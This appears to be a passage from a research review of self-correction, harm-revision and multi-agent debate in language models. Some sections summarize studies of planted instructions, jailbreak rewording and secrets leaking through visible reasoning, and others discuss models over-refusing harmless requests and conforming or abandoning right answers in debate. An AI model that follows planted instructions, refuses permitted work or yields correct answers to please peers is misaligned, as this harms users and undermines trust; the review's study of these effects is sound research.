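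A test, calculator or search engine can supply the missing information. When a program passes its tests, the loop stops before the model can replace a right answer with a wrong one, so the harm rate falls. When a test fails, the model can use the error message to see that something is wrong and often where, so the recovery rate rises. Checkable constraints have a similar effect without a tool, because the model can produce reliable feedback by following a simple procedure.

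Shinn and colleagues tested what each part of their loop contributed on 50 hard Rust programming problems. GPT-4 solved 60% of them in one attempt and 68% with both tests and reflections. With reflections but no tests, it solved only 52%, because it could not identify programs that were already correct and kept editing them. With tests but no reflections, it stayed at 60%. Each 8-point difference is only four problems, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

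Self-correction depends on reliable feedback. On MBPP, another set of programming problems, the loop lowered GPT-4's Python score from 80.1% to 77.1%. The loop stops when a program passes all the tests the model wrote for it, but 16.3% of the programs that passed on MBPP were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval.

A checkable task does not guarantee success either. Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Critique*, reran a single round of Self-Refine and Reflexion on five tasks, including Game of 24, where a little arithmetic is enough to check an answer. On that game, Self-Refine raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 17.3% to 33.7% but lowered DeepSeek-R1's from 84.7% to 52.0%. These are the average accuracies over all five tasks:

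| Model | First answer | Self-Refine | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 30% | 25% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 36% | 34% |
| o3-mini | 73% | 70% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69% | 61% | 55% |

Wan and colleagues were promoting a rival method and may not have implemented the older ones as well as possible. With a third technique, in which the model revises its answer using a checklist, o3-mini's score on Game of 24 fell from 86.7% to 0%. That looks more like a formatting or scoring failure than a loss of reasoning ability, and similar problems could have affected the other results.

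Small models may fail to use even very informative feedback. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan retested models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on questions that each had answered wrongly. They showed each model its faulty reasoning and the correct answer, had it write a hint that did not reveal the answer, and then asked the question again with the hint. Average accuracy rose by only 4.4%. The hints themselves may have contributed even less, because the models retried only the questions they had got wrong, so accuracy could not fall, and a second attempt without a hint would also have corrected some answers. Longer hints were associated with smaller gains and often contained repetition or irrelevant text.

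Even when the feedback is good, self-correction needs to be compared with other ways of using that feedback. Reflexion's baseline on HumanEval was a single program, but the same tests could also have been used to select the best of several independent attempts. Brown and colleagues showed that this kind of selection can be very effective when the tests are reliable. The 11-point gain on HumanEval is evidence that tests help, but not that reflecting on a failed program is better than writing a new one.

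### Training a model to revise

Developers can also train a model to correct itself. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, began with Gemini 1.5 Flash. When they asked it to revise its answers to MATH problems, its accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4%. It corrected its answers to 4.6% of all the problems and spoiled 15.8%. It therefore fixed about 10% of its initially wrong answers (the recovery rate) and spoiled 30% of its initially correct ones (the harm rate).

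Training on examples of successful corrections did not help much. In one version, the model's second answers scored 1.8 points higher than its first. When the researchers added examples in which both answers were right, to discourage harmful changes, the gain disappeared because the model stopped changing its answers. The examples also contained the original model's mistakes, so as training went on, the model got better at correcting those but worse at correcting its own new ones.

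SCoRe uses reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. The first stage rewards good second answers while keeping the first answers close to those of the original model. This prevents the model from learning to improve only its first answer and then repeat it. The second stage rewards good answers on both attempts, with a bonus for correcting a wrong first answer. Training requires the true answers, but the trained model revises without them.

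After this training, the second answer was 4.4 points more accurate than the first. The better-known figure of 15.6 points is the difference between this gain and the 11.2 points the original model lost by revising. Most of that difference comes from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The share of problems that revision changed from right to wrong fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, while the share it changed from wrong to right rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%.

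Kumar and colleagues also tested SCoRe with a fixed number of samples, which most studies of prompting methods did not do. They report that using some of the samples for revisions became more effective than using them all for independent answers. The model had special training, so the result does not show that the 2023 loops work.

Later methods build on the same approach. S²R (2025), as Zhang describes it, uses reinforcement learning to train a model to verify and correct its own answers, with rewards for intermediate steps as well as the final result. Reasoning models also often check and revise their work within a single chain of thought, which leaves less for a separate revision to add. That would fit the losses Wan and colleagues found for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Zhang's reasoning models did improve on GSM8K in several cases, with a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 rising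 from 79.5% to 86.0%, but the extra tokens may explain part of this. Zhang could check the full GSM8K records of only one reasoning model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, and about half of its first chains of thought hit a limit of 1,024 tokens before finishing.

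## Asking models to revise harmful or biased answers

When a model revises a mathematics answer unaided, it must determine whether anything is wrong. A request to remove bias or harmful content already describes what a better answer would look like. If the answer improves, the model may have detected a fault, or it may only have followed an instruction that was missing from the first prompt. Both can make answers safer, but only the ability to detect faults would help a model catch problems that the prompt doesn't mention.

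### Three experiments on bias

*The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023) tested eight Anthropic models with between 810 million and 175 billion parameters, trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer. The models received each question in three versions: alone, with an instruction to avoid bias, and with both that instruction and a prompt to reason first about how to follow it.

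One experiment used BBQ, a benchmark of questions that invite stereotypes. A typical question describes a grandson and grandfather trying to book a cab and asks who was uncomfortable using the phone. Nothing in the text settles this, so the right answer is that it can't be determined. The bias score is 0 if the answers don't lean towards stereotypes and 1 if they all match one. With the question alone, scores reached about 0.20 in the larger models. Adding "Please ensure that your answer is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes" cut the largest model's score by about 43%, and combining that instruction with reasoning cut it by 84% in total.

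In a test of gender stereotypes, the models filled in missing pronouns in sentences about 60 occupations. With no instruction, the probability of a female pronoun correlated at about 0.6 with the real share of women in each job. With the instruction and reasoning, the largest model's correlation fell to about 0, mainly because it switched to neutral pronouns. When it was told to match the employment statistics instead, its correlation rose to nearly 1.

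In the remaining experiment, models judged whether a law professor should admit a student to a class, and only the student's race varied. Given the question alone, the largest model favoured white students by 3 percentage points. With reasoning and the instruction to make a recommendation "in no way based on the race or gender of the student", it overshot and favoured Black students by 7 points. The outcome also depended heavily on the amount of RLHF training. With the instruction but no reasoning, a model of the same size favoured white students by 15 points after 50 steps and Black students by 10 points after 1,000.

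Ganguli and colleagues conclude that the capability emerges at 22 billion parameters. Their strongest evidence is the pronoun test, where the instruction lowered the correlation only in models of at least that size. On BBQ, smaller models had bias scores near zero from the start, so the instruction could reduce them very little. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) disputes the threshold, and later studies found gains in models with 7 billion parameters. As with chain-of-thought prompting, the limit seems to have applied only to models of the time.

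"Self-correction" is a misleading name for these experiments because the model received the instruction before it had answered. No condition included reasoning without the instruction, so we can't tell how much of the 84% came from reasoning alone. Ganguli and colleagues also did not systematically test other wordings.

### Critique and revision in Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, did ask a model to revise an existing answer. Constitutional AI is best known as a training method, but its first stage contains a loop that anyone could run at inference:

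1. The model answers a request that someone wrote to provoke a harmful reply.
2. A fixed prompt asks it to identify ways in which its answer is harmful, unethical or illegal.
3. Another fixed prompt asks it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content.

In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. When asked to critique its answer, the model says this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. It then revises the answer to advise against it. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 versions of the critique and revision prompts, called principles, and picked one at random for each of four rounds.

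They scored the answers with preference models, which predict the choices human raters would make. Harmlessness scores rose with each revision, while helpfulness scores fell. When the researchers read the answers themselves, they found that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm and that the benefit of later revisions was less obvious. They also warned that preference models become less reliable at high scores.

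Small models produced less harmful revisions when they wrote a critique first, but large models did about as well without one. The 52-billion-parameter model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were still generally less harmful than the original answers. This suggests that the improvement probably comes mostly from the request to remove harmful content.

The first answers were also easy to improve because Anthropic had trained the model to be helpful but not to avoid harm, and the first prompt did not ask it to avoid harm. By the standard that Kamoi and colleagues set for self-correction, a fairer baseline would have included the principle in the first prompt. Bai and colleagues needed such a baseline less because they wanted the revisions as training data. The human ratings that made the method well known are of models trained on those revisions, and these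 models do not run the revision loop when they answer.

### Following an instruction or finding a fault

Repeated revision can help separate the two explanations. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, gave a 7-billion-parameter model the same kind of instruction for 5 or 10 rounds. On BBQ, the model reached its best score in the first round, when the instruction accompanied the original question and there was no answer yet to revise. The later rounds, in which the model did revise its answers, left the score unchanged.

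Revision did more when the model had to write non-toxic text. Toxicity scores fell for about six rounds on average before levelling off. Liu and colleagues call this convergence desirable, but the answers could stop changing while still containing some harm.

The researchers also inserted immoral instructions in rounds 2, 5 and 8. The model's internal activations immediately shifted towards toxicity, although it had received only moral instructions until then. It seems to have followed the most recent instruction, whereas it might have resisted if it had understood what was wrong with its earlier text.

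*Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, proposes that moral self-correction is superficial. The researchers identified a direction in Mistral 7B's activations associated with toxicity and measured how close the activations lay to it on a scale from 0 to 2. The value was about 1.03 at worst and 0.98 at best. They argue that the instruction helps the model find a shortcut to an acceptable answer without removing much of the immoral content it represents internally.

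The small size of that shift is weak evidence by itself, because a small change in activations can have a large effect on behaviour. In *Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied six models on four tasks. They measured the shift that a self-correction prompt caused, then added it directly to the activations without the prompt. This could change the model's behaviour more than the prompt did. The result fits the idea that the prompt steers the model towards a stated standard, but that does not make the effect trivial.

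Behavioural evidence is more informative. *Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can recognise that their output is immoral but struggle to identify the cause when they correct it. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) reports that models also fail to use outside feedback effectively on moral questions, whereas in programming a failed test often helps. *Learning to Diagnose and Correct Moral Errors in Large Language Models* (2026) still describes both prompting and fine-tuning for moral behaviour as often brittle, and trains models to reason about why a statement is wrong. These studies are not fully independent, because Guangliang Liu and Kristen Johnson wrote at least three of them with various colleagues. The two with detailed round-by-round results relied mainly on 7-billion-parameter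 models, and current models with extensive safety training may behave differently.

### Refusals and model graders

A model can score perfectly on many safety tests by refusing everything, and on BBQ questions with too little information by always choosing "unknown". The 2024 study of Mistral 7B used only such questions, so it could not have detected a model that did this. Ganguli and colleagues also used versions with enough information to settle the answer. Accuracy on those stayed high with and without the instruction, so their models were not always choosing "unknown".

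Tests made up entirely of harmful requests have the same weakness. They can measure how often revision repairs an unsafe answer (the recovery rate), but a separate test is needed for the part of the harm rate that comes from harmless requests, which a more cautious model might now refuse.

Human ratings depend on how raters treat refusals. In earlier work at Anthropic, raters chose the less harmful answer, which rewarded evasion. For Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues asked raters who saw two equally harmless answers to prefer the one that explained its objections. They suspect that this change narrowed the measured gap between a model trained to avoid harm and one trained only to be helpful.

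Many studies now use a model as the grader, which makes it practical to label thousands of answers. But the grader's mistakes do not average out if it consistently misses one kind of harm. The problem is worse when a technique also uses the grader's labels as feedback, because the answers may then get better labels without becoming less harmful.

### Debating unsafe answers

*RedDebate* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2025) had three models answer a harmful request and then revise their answers after reading one another's, over three rounds. In the most successful version, GPT-4o mini also asked the debaters probing questions. One group of debaters was Mistral 7B, Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-3.5-mini, and the other was Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3-8B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The researchers turned off built-in reasoning in the models that had it.

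They compared debate with unguided self-revision and with self-critique, in which a model revises its answers according to written principles, as in Constitutional AI. The requests came from HarmBench, where the harm is explicit, and CoSafe, which uses less direct requests within conversations. LlamaGuard, a model that classifies content as safe or unsafe, graded every answer. These are the shares it labelled unsafe:

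| Method | HarmBench, Mistral group | HarmBench, Gemma group | CoSafe, Mistral group | CoSafe, Gemma group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 38.7% | 44.4% | 7.4% | 8.1% |
| Self-revision | 32.9% | 37.0% | 7.0% | 7.9% |
| Self-critique with principles | 15.4% | 8.3% | 8.1% | 11.2% |
| Debate | 28.8% | 34.7% | 6.5% | 6.8% |
| Debate with questioner | 21.0% | 28.9% | 4.5% | 5.8% |
| Debate with questioner and written lessons | 15.2% | 6.4% | 3.1% | 3.4% |

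On HarmBench, self-critique did better than either form of debate without lessons, but on CoSafe it did worse and produced a larger share of unsafe answers than a single attempt. Written principles seem to help most when the harm is obvious.

The lessons in the last row are stored explanations of earlier mistakes. Whenever LlamaGuard found an unsafe answer in a debate, GPT-4o mini explained the mistake, and the system added relevant explanations to later prompts. LlamaGuard therefore both supplied the feedback and graded the result, while the self-critique baseline received no such feedback. In other versions, the researchers trained the models on the lessons, which is not an inference-time technique, or turned the lessons into filters that rejected similar requests. The filters lowered the HarmBench figures to 3.6% and 0.2%.

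Most of the benefit came from the lessons. In a separate test on the Mistral group, the lessons lowered the share of unsafe answers from 36.8% to 16.5% in one round, before the models had read anything from one another. The share was 11.7% with three rounds but 18.4% with five.

Asad and colleagues report that debate also led to fewer unsafe answers than self-critique at an equal output-token budget. Self-critique produced about 35% fewer tokens per turn, so they gave it extra revisions until its total output was about as long as a three-round debate. But the debaters probably had the lessons, because without them the Gemma group gave more than three times as many unsafe answers on HarmBench as self-critique did. The budget also excludes what the debaters read, including their peers' answers. The result is evidence for debate combined with learned feedback. A fair test of debate alone would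 give the same lessons to a single model.

A comparison with independent sampling has a different flaw. Asad and colleagues averaged the unsafe share over five samples per request and got 42.7%, compared with 28.9% for debate with a questioner. Drawing more samples cannot be expected to improve an average, so this comparison gives little evidence of what sampling can do. When they counted a request as safe if any of its five samples was safe, the unsafe share fell to 29.7%. A perfect selector would therefore have roughly matched debate without lessons, but no such selector exists.

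LlamaGuard's accuracy is another concern. On 315 answers that people had also labelled, it was right 87% of the time, with 90% precision and 94% recall. If "safe" was the positive class, as the paper's notation suggests, it passed roughly 40% of the answers that people considered unsafe. This estimate is rough because it rests on only about 66 unsafe answers. Even so, the true rates of unsafe answers could be well above those in the table, and a technique that made harm less obvious would look like an improvement.

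The researchers checked for over-refusal using safe questions from XSTest that superficially resemble dangerous ones. The share of these questions that the models answered changed by less than 1 percentage point with written lessons. Combining written lessons with lessons trained into the weights lowered the share from 73.6% to 59.6% for Mistral and from 80.8% to 72.8% for Phi. The filters appeared to raise it by 7 points for Mistral and 9 for Llama, but they can only add refusals, so noise or a difference in setup probably affected these results.

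Asad and colleagues also ran a debate between Grok-4, the full-size DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on HarmBench. Between the first and third rounds, the share of unsafe answers fell from 5.5% to 0.5% for Grok, from 28.3% to 2.5% for DeepSeek and from 9.0% to 1.3% for Gemini. That test had no self-critique baseline, so the models might have improved as much by revising alone. Work from 2024 by Chern, Fan and Liu, which Asad and colleagues cite, offers some separate support for debate. It found that debate with a more capable model can reduce the toxicity of a weaker or compromised one, but it does not replicate RedDebate's comparison with self-critique.

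### Longer reasoning and misuse

A single model can also reason for longer before it responds to someone trying to make it break its rules. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. When the rules were unambiguous, such as a rule to ignore instructions planted in a web page, the success rate of these attempts often fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer.

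The evidence on harmful requests was mixed. Longer reasoning made the models more robust to a fixed collection of known manipulation attempts, but there was little sign that it helped when an automated opponent could keep rewording its requests. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the grader and the models' policies, because many reworded requests no longer showed harmful intent and an informative answer might have been acceptable. That explanation is plausible, and they note that people often disagree about such cases too, but it means the test can't show whether the models became safer.

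Forty people also tried to make o1-preview break its rules, without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning settings and 22.6 at the highest. The averages for the three settings in between were almost the same, at 15.6 to 16.8. Each average is based on only 20 successes.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise on 12 open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using the method from *s1* to vary the length of reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens. With longer reasoning, the rate at which QwQ-32B ignored planted instructions rose from about 35% to 75%, and the rate at which it kept a secret rose from about 60% to 80%. Part of the gain may come from the low starting point, since the shortest budget cuts a reasoning model off almost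 as soon as it starts.

Wu and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to their prompts, which told the models what to protect or ignore. More reasoning gave the models more opportunity to apply a rule they already had, much as it did in the bias experiments. Refusal of harmful requests hardly changed, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70% at every reasoning budget. GPT-4o mini graded the refusals, and because every request was unsafe, the test could not measure over-refusal. Results may also vary because, according to *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), extra computation helps most when a model is already robust.

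Longer reasoning can also make a model less safe if other people can read it. When Wu and colleagues graded the reasoning instead of the final answer, robustness to planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% for a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Some decline is almost inevitable with this measure. If each token has a small, constant probability p of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful token in L tokens is

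1 − (1 − p)^L

If p is 1 in 10,000, that probability is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. How much this matters depends on what appears in the reasoning. A secret that appears in visible reasoning has leaked even if the final answer omits it, but a model that considers a planted instruction and then ignores it has done nothing wrong. Hiding the reasoning may not prevent harm if the model can use tools while it reasons. In a simulation of such tool use, Phi-4-reasoning avoided unsafe actions 100% of the time with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 87% of the time with 8,000.

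## Debate between copies of one model

In self-correction, a model reviews its own answer, while in multi-agent debate it also reviews answers from other instances, so it may encounter reasoning it did not produce itself. In the simplest form of debate, several copies of one model receive the same question and evidence, so their first answers differ only because of random sampling.

### The original procedure

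The best-known version comes from Du, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, which first appeared in 2023. Most of their experiments used three copies of GPT-3.5 and two rounds:

1. In the first round, each copy answers the question independently.
2. In the second, each copy receives the other two answers, including the reasoning, and writes an updated answer.
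3. Any later round repeats the second step with the latest answers. If the copies still disagree at the end, the most common answer wins.

In one problem, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy misread the number of rubies and gave a total of 225 gems, while another correctly answered 595. After reading the correct solution, the first copy corrected the number of rubies but made a new mistake with the emeralds and answered 560. It reached 595 after one more exchange.

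Du and colleagues tested debate on arithmetic, word problems, exam questions, chess and short biographies of computer scientists. They compared it with a single answer and, where possible, with a vote over six independent answers:

| Task | One answer | Vote over six | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0% | 75.0% | 81.8% |
| GSM8K | 77.0% | 81.0% | 85.0% |
| MMLU | 63.9% | 67.0% | 71.1% |
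| Valid chess moves | 29.3% | 36.0% | 45.2% |
| Biographies | 66.0% | – | 73.8% |

GPT-4 also improved, from 82% to 88% on MMLU and from 47% to 56% on MATH. In some debates, every copy began with a wrong answer but the group still reached the right one, which a vote over the first answers cannot do. The researchers show examples of this but do not report how often it happened.

Sharing reasoning seemed to matter. When the copies saw only each other's final answers, the MMLU score after debate was 63.0%, about the same as for a single answer.

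Most of these tests used only 100 questions, so the gains over voting are uncertain. On three different sets of 100 GSM8K problems, debate beat voting by 4, 5 and 8 points. The pooled gain is 5.7 points, with a 95% interval of about ±6.3 points if the two methods' answers are not compared question by question.

The vote was also slightly too small for a fair comparison of total tokens. Its six answers match the debate's six calls, and on GSM8K the vote generated more text than the debate. But by the token formula given earlier, which also counts what the copies read, a debate of this size typically uses as many tokens as 9 independent samples, and up to 12 if the answers are much longer than the prompt.

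### A larger test against voting

Huang and colleagues repeated the GSM8K experiment in 2023 with the same prompts and the same version of GPT-3.5, but used all 1,319 test problems. They ran one more exchange than Du and colleagues usually did, producing nine answers per problem. A single answer scored 76.7%.

| Answers used | Vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.5% | – |
| 6 | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| 9 | 88.2% | 83.0% |

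Debate beat a single answer, so that part of the original result replicated. But a vote over three answers produced most of the gain. The first exchange added less than a point and the second added nothing, while voting kept improving with more answers. When both methods used nine answers, voting led by 5.2 points, far more than sampling error would explain. Its 2.1-point lead with six answers is less certain.

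The two studies may not conflict. In the original experiment, the six-answer vote scored 81% on 100 problems, and a method with a true accuracy of 85% could easily get that score on a sample of that size. Huang and colleagues conclude that debate is better understood as another way to find the answer that samples agree on, with the model doing the counting.

### Settings and prompts

A single design might have done poorly because of its settings, so *Should we be going MAD?* (Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2023) tested many settings, varying the number of agents, the number of rounds and the prompts. The tests mostly used GPT-3.5, on seven sets of medical, reasoning and chess questions. They compared three debate systems, including the one by Du and colleagues, with voting and other methods.

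No method won on all seven datasets. On average, the original debate procedure, self-consistency and a single answer each scored between 52% and 53% at their best settings. Medprompt, which votes over answers to differently shuffled versions of the question, reached 54%. Du and colleagues had found a large lead for debate over voting on a chess benchmark, but this did not replicate on a short version of that benchmark, where debate scored 26% and voting 27%.

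Picking the best settings after seeing the scores can inflate a result, as it did for emotional prompts, so Smit and colleagues also chose each method's settings on some datasets and tested them on others. Self-consistency and Medprompt scored highest on the medical questions, and a single answer beat the original debate procedure on the other questions.

The same study also has the best evidence that tuning a debate can help. In one system, Multi-Persona, an "angel" answers, a "devil" disagrees, and a judge decides between them. It was usually the worst method on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Smit and colleagues then added an instruction to agree with the other agent a certain percentage of the time. At 90%, Multi-Persona became the best method on MedQA, ahead of Medprompt and self-consistency.

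The 90% agreement setting was chosen on 376 questions from MedQA, so the test was not fully independent. The setting also worked with GPT-4 but not with Mixtral 8x7B, an open model. On a set of counter-intuitive arithmetic problems, more disagreement helped. A devil's advocate that agrees 90% of the time has largely stopped debating, so the result is as much evidence that compulsory disagreement does harm as that discussion helps.

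A better prompt for a single agent can have much the same effect as adding more agents. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Bounds of LLM Reasoning*, compared GPT-3.5 with and without one worked example in the prompt. These are averages over commonsense questions, GSM8K and a set of logic problems:

| Prompt | One agent | Debate among three |
|---|---|---|
| No worked example | 67.4% | 71.7% |
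| One worked example | 75.6% | 73.9% |

The worked example raised the single agent's accuracy by about 8 points but the debate's by only 2. On GSM8K alone, it raised the single agent's accuracy from 69% to 83%. Debate may therefore encourage some of the same careful reasoning that a good example encourages with less computation. However, two of the three datasets had only 100 questions, and neither difference between one agent and three is clearly larger than sampling error.

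Du and colleagues found a different pattern when they gave GPT-3.5 eight worked examples and tested it on 100 GSM8K problems. A single answer scored 81%, a vote 84% and debate 89%. Good examples evidently don't always remove debate's lead, but the sample was again small, and a much larger test on the same task by Huang and colleagues favoured voting.

Nearly all of these experiments also use a similar design, in which every agent reads every other agent's full message and a vote decides the final answer. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a review of 141 studies, finds that researchers adopted this design by convention, without systematically comparing it with alternatives. This design's failures are therefore weaker evidence against designs that few people have tried.

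### Why discussion may not help on average

Two studies from 2025 widened the comparison with voting. In *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues pointed out that papers introducing new debate methods often compared them only with a direct answer from a single model. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi later extracted Zhang and colleagues' results and found that debate systems beat self-consistency in 19% of the comparisons. On average, the multi-agent systems scored 7.3 points below self-consistency and 5.8 points below a single answer. Zhang and colleagues did not match tokens or cost, but that cannot explain why systems that made more calls did worse than one answer.

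In the other study, *Debate or Vote* by Choi, Zhu and Li, five agents answered independently and then debated. The baseline was a vote on their first answers, which makes the comparison particularly clean. The vote needed only the first step of the debate, so it must have used less compute. Over 14 combinations of model and benchmark, a single answer averaged 67.0%, the vote 74.7% and the debate 71.5%. Sampling added about 7.6 points, and discussion then took away about 3.1. The vote did at least as well as the debate in 8 of the 14 combinations.

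Choi and colleagues explain this by modelling an agent's chance of being right during debate as a martingale, a random process whose expected next value is the same as its current value. In this model, discussion corrects some agents and misleads others, but the two effects cancel on average.

A simple case shows the logic. Suppose each agent is right with probability p. In an exchange, it keeps its own answer with probability w and otherwise copies a randomly chosen peer. Its chance of being right afterwards is

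wp + (1 − w)p = p

so the exchange has no effect on the average agent. But it does affect the vote, because copying makes the agents' answers less independent. As calculated earlier, a vote over three independent answers that are each right 60% of the time is right 64.8% of the time on a two-option question. If copying continues until all three hold the answer that one of them started with, the vote is right only 60% of the time. The debate in the study fell between a single answer and the independent vote, as this argument would predict if copying were only partial.

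The simple case assumes that all the agents start out equally accurate, that none has a tool or private evidence to check answers, and, most importantly, that a right answer is no more persuasive than an equally common wrong one. But if agents can recognise sound reasoning, those with wrong answers will switch more often than those with right ones, and average accuracy will rise.

Accuracy can also rise if agents adopt the majority answer instead of copying at random. In the example, this would raise each agent's accuracy from 60% to 64.8%, the same as a majority vote without discussion. To do better than the vote, agents must sometimes recognise that the majority is wrong.

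Sajjadi Mohammadabadi describes the more general case using the recovery and harm rates used earlier for self-correction. If both rates stay constant, each exchange moves average accuracy towards the same break-even point, so debate helps agents that start below it and harms those above it. The martingale is the special case in which gains and losses are equal from the start. Real rates probably change with the number of peers that agree, so this description is also only approximate.

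### The 2026 tests on open models

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, ran the original procedure on 23 open models, from one with 0.6 billion parameters to one with 109 billion. Three copies answered over three rounds, and the baseline was a vote over nine independent answers. Each task had 100 questions, and these are the averages over all the models:

| Task | One answer | Debate | Vote over nine |
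|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |
| Average | 80.4% | 84.4% | 84.8% |

Debate's gain over a single answer replicated well. On MMLU it was 6.6 points, close to the 7.2 points that Du and colleagues found with GPT-3.5. However, debate's advantage over voting did not replicate. Debate and voting were statistically indistinguishable on three tasks, and voting was significantly better on CommonsenseQA.

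Debate also used more compute. Both methods generated about the same amount of text, but debate processed 3.4 times as many tokens, counting both input and output, and took 1.6 times as long. By the one-sided rule for equal compute, this rules out a worthwhile gain from debate here, except one too small for the test to detect.

During discussion, agents changed from wrong to right in 7.6% of cases and from right to wrong in 4.0%, so average correctness rose instead of staying constant as in a martingale. Teams of identical copies overturned 42.9% of the wrong majorities from the first round. Discussion therefore did more than count votes, but sampling the same number of answers independently worked at least as well.

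On biographies, debate raised the share of checkable claims that were correct only from 54.6% to 55.6%. The original study, which scored biographies differently, found a gain of almost 8 points. Pooling nine independent biographies gave 64.6%, but there is no simple way to take a vote over biographies, and that figure depends partly on how Ferreira and colleagues pooled them.

They also found a fault that can make debate look worse than it is. Every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can process at once. When models that reason at length debated, the transcript filled the window and left no room for a reply. The models then returned empty answers, which the scoring program marked as wrong. In debates among seven copies of Qwen3.5-27B, at least 93% of the final answers on some tasks were empty. Debate appeared to trail voting by an average of 1.8 points across the team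 sizes before the researchers enlarged the window, and the difference was 0.1 points afterwards. Earlier studies that found debate worse than voting may have had the same problem if their transcripts were long. It is unlikely to explain the 2023 result on GSM8K, because GPT-3.5's answers were short.

If copies of one model are too similar, giving them different roles might make their discussions more useful. Du and colleagues found that casting the copies as a professor, a doctor and a mathematician raised the MMLU score from 71.1% to 74.2%. In the larger study, however, three nearly identical roles lowered accuracy by 4.3 points on GSM8K and 7.3 on CommonsenseQA compared with a debate without roles. More varied roles did slightly less harm, so the problem seems to have been the roles themselves. These roles were deliberately eccentric, though, and included a Zen master who speaks in riddles.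 Varying the temperature among independent samples made no detectable difference.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, tested whether agents need to read one another's answers. They gave difficult mathematics and exam questions to teams of ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B or Ministral 3 8B, for three rounds. Copies were asked to revise their answers after reading either those of their nine peers (debate) or only their own previous answer (self-correction). In every configuration, the accuracy of debate was equal to or lower than that of self-correction, and debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens.

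That result does not show that self-correction works, because ten copies that revise separately still provide ten fairly independent answers and so keep much of the benefit of a vote. Reading peers' responses added nothing to that benefit. The length limits may have put debate at a disadvantage, because each copy saw at most 140 tokens of a peer's reasoning. For Llama and Ministral, the researchers used only 100 questions per benchmark, too few to detect differences of a few points. The evidence for Qwen is much stronger, with 1,017 mathematics problems and three runs.

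### Agents that abandon right answers

Conformity is the tendency of agents to adopt the answer most of their peers gave, whether or not the reasoning is sound. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that agents conformed in up to 85.5% of cases, depending on the model and task. Seeing two peers was enough to produce high rates of conformity. In the worst configuration, up to 70% of initially correct agents abandoned their answer after reading their peers' responses.

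Training models to be helpful may be part of the cause. Reinforcement learning from human feedback tends to reward agreement with the user, and a model may also come to agree too readily with its peers. Du and colleagues described their agents as "agreeable" and found some support for this. After debating MMLU questions, copies of a Llama model without such training reached a consensus 74% of the time, whereas copies of a chat version always did. When the prompt encouraged agents to rely more on their own answers, they took longer to agree, but their final answers were more accurate.

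Conformity does not always change the outcome. If four of five agents agree at first and the fifth gives in, the majority answer is the same as it would have been without discussion, whether it is right or wrong. Debate does worse than a vote over the first answers only when a wrong minority persuades enough of a correct majority to switch, or when the first answers are so scattered that a few early changes decide the vote. In the errors Wang and colleagues examined, the most common pattern was a wrong answer spreading through a group, even when most of its members had started with the right one.

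Bertalanič and Fortuna also report that in up to 32.3% of cases, a team's final vote rejected a right answer that at least one agent had produced. Ordinary voting also discards right answers that few agents give, so only part of this loss comes from discussion.

A more serious consequence is that agreement stops being a useful sign of accuracy. In an experiment by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi with five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, all five agents gave the same wrong answer on 16.4% of questions after debating, compared with 2.4% for five independent samples. Anyone who trusted unanimous answers and checked only disputed ones would therefore miss many more errors after a debate than before it.

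Telling agents to disagree does not clearly help, as the angel and devil example showed. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue that debate usually rewards agents either for reaching consensus, which leads them to drop disagreements that contain useful information, or for winning, which leads them to write misleading arguments. They propose a collaborative format and report that it beats earlier kinds of debate, though their tests paired different models.

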